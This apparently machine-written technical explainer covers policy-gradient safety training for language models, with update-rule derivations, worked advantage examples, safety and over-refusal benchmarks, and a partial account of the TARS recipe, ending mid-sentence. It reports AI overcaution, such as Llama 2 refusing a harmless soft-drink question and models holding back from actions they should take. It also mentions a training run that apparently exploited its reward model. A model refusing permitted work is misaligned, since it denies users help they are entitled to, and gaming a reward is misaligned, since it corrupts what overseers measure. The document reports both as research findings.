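# Policy-gradient training for safety in instruction-tuned language models

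## What safety training tries to change in a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, most of it from the web, after which it can continue almost anything, including instructions for a crime. Safety training comes later and aims to make harmful responses unlikely while keeping the useful ones. In policy-gradient methods, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. These methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions.

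### The starting model and the training loop

A model that has only been through that first stage is called a *base model*, and it is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with further questions about Germany and Italy. An *instruction-tuned model* has gone through a second stage of training, on requests paired with good replies, and answers that the capital is Paris. Safety training by policy gradient normally starts with an instruction-tuned model, which needs this training partly because it already does what users ask.

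The text a user sends is the *prompt* and the text that comes back is the *response*. Since software usually draws tokens at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, the same prompt can bring a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. Researchers therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over responses, which they call the *policy*. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

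$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<t}$ the part of it already written, and $\theta$ the model's weights. Safety training adjusts $\theta$ to shift this distribution. A response that has become rare can still occur, particularly when an attacker searches for a prompt that elicits it, because training doesn't write a rule into the model.

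The loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, some harmful and usually some harmless.
2. Sample one or more responses to each from the current policy.
3. Score every response. The score may come from a reward model (a second model that outputs a number for a prompt and its response), from written rules, or from several such parts together.
4. Adjust the weights so that responses which beat a reference score become more likely and the others less likely. Then go back to the first step with the changed policy.

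Most set-ups also keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalize the policy for drifting from it. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a training loop of this kind on Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, after a light supervised warm-up. They sampled eight responses to each of 2,000 prompts and went through the set three times, for a total of about 48,000 scored responses. Training took five to ten hours on four GPUs.

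### Which responses the developer wants

For some years safety training mostly taught a choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI moved away from that choice for its GPT-5 model. Four kinds of response matter for what follows:

- A full answer, for a request that poses no material risk.
- A plain refusal, of the "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" sort.
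- A refusal with support, which declines, gives a short reason and offers something useful instead, such as a safer route to the user's underlying goal.
- A safe completion, which helps as far as the developer's safety policy allows. Asked about the methods of car thieves, for instance, the model may give a broad overview of well-known ones but no working instructions.

A plain comply-or-refuse boundary is flawed because it depends on guessing what the user intends. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model whose safety training centred on refusals, how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave a full technical answer when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter wording asked for the same information. GPT-5, given the technical phrasing, withheld the specifications and pointed to fire-safety standards and certified equipment.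 Because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides safety training, Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in that respect. One received safe-completion training, in which the reward counts helpfulness only to the extent that the output is safe. It did better than the other model on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) and about equally well on openly malicious ones.

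### Refusing too much

A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. The milder and more common form of this failure is *over-refusal*, which means declining a request that has a safe and helpful answer. It can happen with harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program, and "Where can I buy a can of coke?", which asks about a soft drink. The original chat version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, responded to the coke question by stating that it contained a harmful and illegal request.

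*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 250 safe prompts worded similarly to unsafe ones, such as "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, such as "kill a person". Llama 2 with its standard system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, partly refused another 21.6%, and fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. An early instruction-tuned model from Mistral answered nearly all the safe prompts but also most of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues suspect that models over-refuse because they have learned to refuse in response to single words, such as "killing", that occur almost only in unsafe examples during safety training.

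Röttger and colleagues accept that some needless refusals can be worthwhile, since a needless refusal does no obvious harm by itself and allowing some may make a model much safer on prompts that matter. Models seem to show this tradeoff. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model rejected toxic prompts and how often it rejected safe ones.

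But safety training can greatly increase refusals of safe prompts while only slightly reducing harmful responses. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a baseline called DirectRefusal on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). The baseline lowered the rate of harmful responses on one benchmark from 38.2% to 33.1%, but raised over-refusal, measured as refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, from 0.8% to 32%. The paper's own method, a policy-gradient rule with supervised examples of safe answers added, brought the harmful rate down to 3.2% with over-refusal at 1.2%. The correlation that Cui and colleagues found therefore reflects how developers had trained their models up to 2024 and is not inevitable. Policy-gradient training does not always prevent over-refusal, however. Ordinary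 GRPO, a rule that compares responses to the same prompt with one another, raised it from 0.4% to 25.6% on one of the four models in the comparison, an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1.

### What the main training methods learn from

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the policy to imitate demonstrations token by token. A person or, often, a stronger model writes a good response $y$ to each prompt $x$, and training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For safety, the demonstrations might be refusals of harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones. The data contain no bad responses to avoid, and the loss gives no credit to a different but equally good response. SFT is the usual way to make an instruction-tuned model, and it is often used as a short warm-up before reinforcement learning.

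*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) learns from pairs. To borrow an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment; one response drafts a polite apology, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. A demonstration set holds only the polite draft, while a preference pair holds both, with a label for the better one. DPO adjusts the policy directly on such pairs, with no separate reward model, by minimising

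$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_+$ is the preferred response, $y_-$ the other, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls when the policy raises the preferred response, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises the rejected one. The pairs usually come from a fixed collection, so they may contain mistakes that the model in training no longer makes and miss the ones it has picked up.

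Policy-gradient training updates a model using scores on responses sampled from its current policy, so the scored responses change as the policy does. It doesn't require reference answers, only a procedure that can rate any response, such as a safety classifier or a checklist. However, sampling takes a lot of compute, the training depends heavily on the score, and an update can only strengthen behavior the policy already produces occasionally. If every sampled response to a harmful prompt is equally unsafe, comparing them provides no training signal.

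### Measures and benchmarks

Safety benchmarks consist of prompts and a way of judging the responses. HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them purely textual, and serves to compare attacks and defences on equal terms. An attack here is a method for finding prompts that get a model to exhibit a given behaviour. For $N$ attack prompts $x_i$ aimed at behaviour $b$, with $f(x_i)$ the model's response and $c$ a classifier that outputs 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not, the attack success rate is

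$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), b\big)$$

The *defence success rate* is one minus this figure, and it means little unless the attack is named. Kim and colleagues average it over four attacks, two of which require access to the model's internals and two of which require only its replies. The *share of unsafe responses* is a looser measure. It is the fraction of responses to a set of harmful prompts that a judge labels unsafe, whether or not anyone has tuned the prompts against the model.

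The other measure is *compliance on harmless prompts*, which *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines as the proportion of benign prompts that get an appropriate response and no refusal. XSTest is the common test set for it. OR-Bench is a larger one, with 80,000 machine-written prompts that look harmful but are not, a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a data set for both training and testing. It combines both harmful and benign requests with both plain and adversarial wording, so some of its prompts look like jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) but ask for nothing harmful.

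A safety score cannot replace a compliance score, because a needless refusal is safe text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that LlamaGuard-3, a widely used safety classifier, would correctly label such a refusal "safe" and so miss the failure. Even for a single measure, results depend on the judge. Röttger and colleagues read Llama 2's responses to the safe prompts and counted 59.6% as full or partial refusals, while a search for stock phrases found 48.4% and GPT-4 found 36%. The phrase search also marked a helpful reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear". Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens a model may generate before judging can change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Small differences between papers are therefore weak evidence, and comparisons within one paper that use the same judge are much more reliable.

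In commercial systems, a separate classifier may block a request before the model has written anything. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and that the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, which training the model's responses cannot change.

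XSTest is nearly saturated for the strongest models. The six in the same study refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe prompts, but they refused 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set of benign prompts. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether models can decide when to go ahead with an action in someone's software, reports that models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. A near-perfect XSTest score in a training paper therefore shows little more than that the method avoided the crudest kind of over-refusal.

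### From REINFORCE to GRPO

The basic update rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for neural networks in general. It subtracts a reference score from the reward, then multiplies the result by the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action more likely.

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set what became the standard recipe for language models. Lambert summarises it in three steps: fine-tune the model on about 10,000 demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then optimise the policy against that reward model on about 31,000 prompts. The last step used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later, more elaborate policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can go and trains an additional model to predict rewards. OpenAI then used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT.

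PPO can require four models in memory at once and is hard to tune. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that most of its machinery guards against destructive updates, which are rare when training instruction-tuned models. Reinforcement learning traditionally starts from a random policy, which one noisy update can ruin, whereas an instruction-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their runs, PPO's limit on updates took effect less than 5% of the time. A plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO, a REINFORCE variant that samples several responses per prompt, beat both PPO and DPO. The comparison used summaries and general dialogue data rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it does not show which method produces the safest model.

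GRPO, also from 2024, likewise drops PPO's additional model and compares several responses to one prompt. It spread with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning. In July 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) called GRPO a new mainstream paradigm, while *MM-Doc-R1* (2026), from April, described PPO as the most widely adopted method and GRPO as gaining ground. Chen and colleagues describe GRPO as widely used for safety alignment in particular. These descriptions are introductory remarks, not counts of how often each method is used. Even less is known about the leading commercial models, because their developers publish only parts of their recipes. However, reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power used to train them, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used a reinforcement-learning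 stage to teach GPT-5 safe completions.

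## How the policy-gradient update works

Each round of training ends by updating the model's weights. The rules in the REINFORCE family all get the direction of this update from the same short derivation. They differ in which reference score they subtract from the reward, how they rescale the result, and whether they limit the step size.

### From expected reward to a gradient

Take a single prompt $x$. Training tries to raise the average reward of the policy's responses to it:

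$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest. The score of a given text does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

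The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because the terms are no longer weighted by their probabilities. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, and putting this into the sum brings the weights back:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

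The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so it can be estimated from a few samples. The software samples a response, scores it, computes the weight change that would make that response more likely, and multiplies that change by the score.

The update uses the reward only as a number and doesn't need to differentiate it, so any procedure that rates responses can supply it. In code, the update minimises $-r(x,y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss with a sampled response in place of the demonstration, weighted by the reward.

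The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the basic update multiplies every token's gradient by the same number. If a long answer scores badly because of one dangerous sentence, the update lowers the probability of the harmless sentences too.

REINFORCE is an acronym for its update formula, which Lambert quotes from Williams as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$.

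### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Updates computed from raw rewards are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, and a single weight, the log-odds of the first response. The rewards are 11 and 10, and the true gradient is 0.25. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ equals $+0.5$ for the first response and $-0.5$ for the second, so one sample gives an estimate of either $5.5$ or $-5$. These average to 0.25, but half of the updates are large steps in the wrong direction. Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards removes the noise in this example, because the two estimates become $0.5 \times 0.5$ and $(-0.5) \times (-0.5)$, which both equal 0.25.

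The subtraction leaves the average alone because probabilities always sum to one. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline may depend on the prompt, and a good one does. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the option that needs the least computation, a running average of all rewards so far. In safety training, that average would be a poor baseline for many prompts. If the policy already refuses a crude request 95% of the time and gives in to a clever jailbreak 90% of the time, nearly every response to the first will score above a shared baseline and nearly every response to the second will score below it. Averaging the rewards of other responses to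 the same prompt adjusts the baseline to each prompt's difficulty. It also meets the condition in the proof, as *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) points out, provided the average excludes the response being scored.

The difference $r - b$, after any rescaling, is the *advantage*. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

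### The KL penalty and the two places for it

Left to itself, the update will chase the score wherever it leads, including into text that no longer reads well. The penalty for drifting from the frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ guards against this. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities on responses drawn from the policy. The objective becomes

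$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

with $\beta$ setting the price. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that maximises it, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A reward gap of 1 between two responses thus multiplies the odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ahmadian and colleagues used for dialogue, the factor is about 22,000. At $\beta = 1$ it is 2.7. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows how strongly the price matters, and that a response with zero probability under the starting model keeps it.

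The older place for the penalty is *inside the reward*. The software subtracts the log-ratio from the score and treats the result as an ordinary reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the starting model gave a refusal a probability of 0.05 and the policy now gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the refusal's reward. This reward depends on the weights, but differentiating it only adds a term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient.

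GRPO made the other place popular. There the penalty is a separate term *in the loss*, next to the policy-gradient term, and the software differentiates an estimate of the divergence directly. This is easy to get wrong. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two per-token estimates in both places. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the starting model gives a token, divided by the probability that the policy gives it. The first estimate, K1, is $-\log q_t$, and the second, K3, is $q_t - 1 - \log q_t$. Both have the right average value. Their gradients are another matter:

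| Estimate and place | Gradient | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
| K1 in the loss | biased | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO's usual choice) | biased | stable |

When K1 is in the loss, differentiating it removes the starting model, and what remains averages to zero, so the term adds noise without keeping the policy near the starting model. K3 in the loss does pull the policy towards the starting model, but it follows the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, warn that K3's ratio can become enormous when a token that the starting model used often has become very rare under the policy. They recommend using half the squared log-ratio as the loss term instead, since its gradient matches that of the intended penalty. Their warning matters for safety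 training, which should make the tokens that open a harmful answer rare. Shah and colleagues found that the unbiased version also gave better models, but they trained on mathematics problems, with RLOO and five responses per prompt.

A safety team can also choose which prompts the penalty applies to. Chen and colleagues apply it only to harmless prompts, which protects helpful answers without keeping the policy close to the starting model's harmful ones.

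### PPO and the rules that simplify it

PPO adds two pieces of machinery to the basic gradient. The first is a *value model*, a further language model that reads a partial response and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of a token then measures how the outcome compares with that prediction, so different tokens in one response can receive different advantages. The second is *clipping*. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the current batch, and let $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ say how far a token's probability has moved since. PPO maximises

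$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely, its gradient drops to zero, and the same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. Clipping matters only when the software takes several steps on one batch. At the first step every ratio is 1, and PPO's policy step is an ordinary policy-gradient step.

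**RLOO** drops both pieces. It samples $K$ responses to each prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and uses the mean of the others as each one's baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)\big)$$

Every token of the response gets the same advantage. The KL penalty usually goes into the reward.

**GRPO** keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value model with a comparison inside the group:

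$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's times a constant factor, as the second form of the RLOO formula shows. This factor only changes the effective learning rate.

**REINFORCE++** also keeps the clipping and drops the value model, but compares each response with the whole training batch, often a thousand responses or more. It needs only one response per prompt:

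$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $A_i$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. A second version, which Hu and colleagues call "REINFORCE++ w/ Baseline", samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then normalises over the batch. It also moves the KL penalty into the loss.

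| Rule | Where the baseline comes from | Clipping | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | value model, token by token | yes | policy, reference model, reward model, value model |
| RLOO | other responses to the prompt | no | policy, reference model, reward model |
| GRPO | mean of the prompt's group | yes | policy, reference model, reward model |
| REINFORCE++ | mean of the batch | yes | policy, reference model, reward model |

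The value model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically a large language model and must be trained alongside the policy. The other entries can vary with the setup. A run needs no reward model if a program can check the written rules, and no reference model if there is no KL penalty. Using a separate model to score harm adds one model to every row.

The usual GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its length, as the PPO formula above does. Lambert gives an example with two responses of four and seven tokens and equal advantages, where each token of the shorter one gets a gradient of 0.25 and each token of the longer one gets 0.14. In safety training, this favours curt refusals. If a curt refusal of 12 tokens and a considerate one of 120 have the same advantage, each token of the curt one gets ten times the weight. For the same reason, the loss penalises each token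 of a long harmful answer less than each token of a short one. Dividing by a fixed length, or by the total number of tokens in the batch, removes the imbalance.

### Four responses to one borderline request

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars, and the policy produces four responses. Each has a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The developer rewards safety alone, so $r = s$. The four rewards have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.41.

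| Response | $s$ | $h$ | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer with working instructions | 0 | 0.9 | −0.87 | −1.59 |
| B: bare refusal | 1 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| C: refusal with useful alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| D: partial answer with a few risky details | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

For response A, RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three, $(1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.87$, from 0. GRPO divides $0 - 0.65$ by 0.41. (These figures use the standard deviation with $K$ in the denominator. Software that uses $K-1$ gives −1.38, 0.74, 0.74 and −0.11.)

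Both rules reinforce a bare refusal (B) and a refusal that offers something useful (C) equally each time it is sampled, because the reward doesn't measure helpfulness. But the policy samples common responses more often, so it reinforces them more often. If the starting model produces bare refusals more often, B will become more likely relative to C. A reward that also counts helpfulness, or treats safety as a constraint, distinguishes the two.

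D's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. Alongside two perfectly safe responses, D comes out slightly below average. In a group of three copies of A and one D, the same text would get an advantage of $+0.6$ with RLOO and $+1.73$ with GRPO, and the update would make it more likely, including its risky details. Chen and colleagues identify this as a weakness of group comparison on hard prompts, because the best response in a bad group gets a positive advantage even if it is unsafe.

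Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback that this table doesn't show. If a safety classifier gives four acceptable responses scores of 0.98, 1, 1 and 0.992, the differences follow the same pattern as before but are fifty times smaller. RLOO's advantages shrink in proportion, to −0.017, 0.009, 0.009 and −0.001. GRPO's stay at −1.59, 0.86, 0.86 and −0.12, so classifier noise drives as large an update as a real difference between a dangerous answer and a safe one. No normalised advantage in a group of $K$ can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, so Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the advantage explodes in such groups.

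GRPO's advantage is provably a biased estimate. Part of the bias is a factor of $1 - 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses sampled per prompt. This factor is harmless because it applies equally to every response. The more important bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on the response's own reward and varies from prompt to prompt. The argument for normalising over the whole batch instead is that, with a thousand responses, a single reward barely changes the standard deviation.

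Lambert gives a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. A group with little spread in its rewards may come from a hard prompt on which only one sample succeeded, and that sample is worth learning from. With eight responses and a reward of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, a lone safe response gets $+2.65$ under GRPO, compared with $+1$ for each safe response when four of the eight are safe. RLOO also favours the lone success, but by less, with $+1$ in the first case and $+0.57$ in the second. Whether the extra weight helps probably depends on how reliable the safety score is.

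With REINFORCE++, if the whole batch had a mean safety score of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.3, A would get an advantage of −2.83, B and C 0.5 each, and D −0.83. D now counts as clearly bad because most responses elsewhere in the batch, many of them to easy or harmless prompts, scored higher.

### When every response gets the same reward

If all $K$ rewards for a prompt equal some constant $c$, the mean of the other responses' rewards is also $c$, so RLOO gives every response an advantage of $c - c = 0$. GRPO gives $0/(0+\varepsilon) = 0$. The policy-gradient term for that prompt is therefore zero whether the responses were all safe or all harmful, and only other terms in the loss, such as the KL penalty, still act on it.

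For a group of safe responses this is fine, since the policy has little left to learn there. The groups of harmful ones are the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models with ordinary GRPO and a reward of safe or unsafe, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. They give the chance that a group contains both kinds. If each response is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others, it is

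$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

For $K = 8$, this probability is 99% at $p = 0.5$, but 34% at $p = 0.05$ and 8% at $p = 0.01$. Doubling the group size to 16 raises the probability at $p = 0.05$ to 56%, but requires twice as many samples. The model therefore learns least from the prompts on which it most needs correction. A graded score helps somewhat because two unsafe responses rarely get the same score, although the update may then reinforce the less harmful one.

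With its batch baseline, REINFORCE++ can assign nonzero advantages even when all responses to a prompt get the same score. If eight harmful responses all score 0, they fall below the batch mean, get negative advantages and become less likely. However, the update doesn't indicate which safe response should replace them. The version of REINFORCE++ that first subtracts the group's mean gives all eight an advantage of zero, as GRPO does.

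### What comparisons of the rules have found

The best-known comparison is that of Ahmadian and colleagues. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an openly available base model, on a data set of Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and Llama-7B on the dialogues only. All the reinforcement-learning methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model in each setting. GPT-4 then compared each method's responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference responses from the data. The win rates, in percent, were:

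| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The headline claim that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points refers to the vanilla policy gradient, a token-by-token form of REINFORCE. This form still trains a baseline model, so it saves no memory. Based on the win rates, it led PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. REINFORCE on whole responses, which needs no baseline model, led PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points, and RLOO with four responses led by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1. DPO beat plain REINFORCE on both dialogue tasks.

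Ahmadian and colleagues also tested PPO's $\lambda$ setting. At 1, the advantage uses the full observed reward. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but adds bias, because the advantage relies more on the value model's estimates. Reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. They attribute this to there being little noise to remove, since after the first token, the fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of its probability on a single token at each step and over 90% on the top sixteen.

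The size of the largest gap is somewhat suspect. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's 60.6, so the PPO run may have converged on very short answers that the judge scored poorly. RLOO was also tried with three learning rates and PPO with two.

The result is even weaker evidence about safety. The dialogue data include harmful requests, but GPT-4 was told to judge only which response was more helpful, so it could prefer a harmful answer to a sound refusal. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that low reward variance is desirable for safety, since a rare terrible response can do great damage. PPO had the lowest variance, at 2.3, compared with 2.7 for REINFORCE and 3.1 for RLOO with four responses. Very short answers may explain PPO's low variance too.

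Later comparisons find the value model unnecessary but differ on what should replace it. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 general prompts, using a reward model built from about 700,000 human preferences. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, about the same as GRPO's 46.8 with four. RLOO scored 44.6 with four. GRPO's reward rose quickly while its policy moved far from the starting model, which Hu and colleagues took as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model.

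The developers of REINFORCE++ found larger differences in mathematics. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95% of them and none of the next year's, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of them and 2.5% of the next year's. In a task where the model solves problems by writing and running code, the version of REINFORCE++ with a group baseline averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. The developers also cite a separate 16,000-GPU-hour study that found batch normalisation only "slightly superior" to GRPO's.

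*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compares REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO on agents that answer questions by searching. GRPO runs often collapsed, while REINFORCE and PPO converged stably. PPO did better than GRPO on questions that need one search step, but GRPO did better on those that need several. These results suggest that PPO's extra components are sometimes useful, and that an update rule that performs best in one setting can be unstable in another.

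None of these comparisons involves training a model for safety while changing only the update rule. Chen and colleagues train for safety, but GRPO is the only plain policy-gradient rule they test. It lowered the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench by 6 to 34 percentage points across four reasoning models. The smallest drop was on Qwen3-4B, from 38.2% to 32.6%, and that model's rate on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. Their full method keeps GRPO's comparison of responses and brought the StrongREJECT rate down to 0%, so the improvement came from what they added around the update: the supervised safe answers, the KL penalty on harmless prompts, a filter that keeps the most informative samples, and separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests.

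## Preparing the starting model and the training prompts

Before the first policy-gradient update, a developer has to decide whether to use reinforcement learning at all, how many demonstrations to train on first, and which prompts to sample responses to. The most complete open study of these decisions is TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), which Kim and colleagues developed on Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. TARS trains the model to write out its reasoning about a request before answering, so some of the findings may apply only to reasoning models.

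### The TARS recipe

The warm-up uses 1,000 harmful prompts from three public data sets. DeepSeek-R1 generated four responses to each prompt, along with its reasoning. Kim and colleagues removed the responses with empty reasoning, which left about 3,600 examples. The answers do not all have to be safe, because the warm-up only has to teach the format and show the model a range of ways to reason about a risky request, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen or weaken.

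GRPO then trains the model on 2,000 other prompts, with eight sampled responses to each. The harmful prompts come from public data sets and from an automated search for prompts that worked against the warmed-up model. The harmless ones are ordinary instructions and *ambiguous* prompts from OR-Bench, which look harmful but are not. Kim and colleagues trained five versions of the model, with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training prompts.

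The reward depends on the kind of prompt. For a harmful prompt, a moderation classifier rates the final answer in categories such as violence and hate, and $m$ is the highest rating. For a harmless prompt, a general preference model called GRM scores the answer, and the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1:

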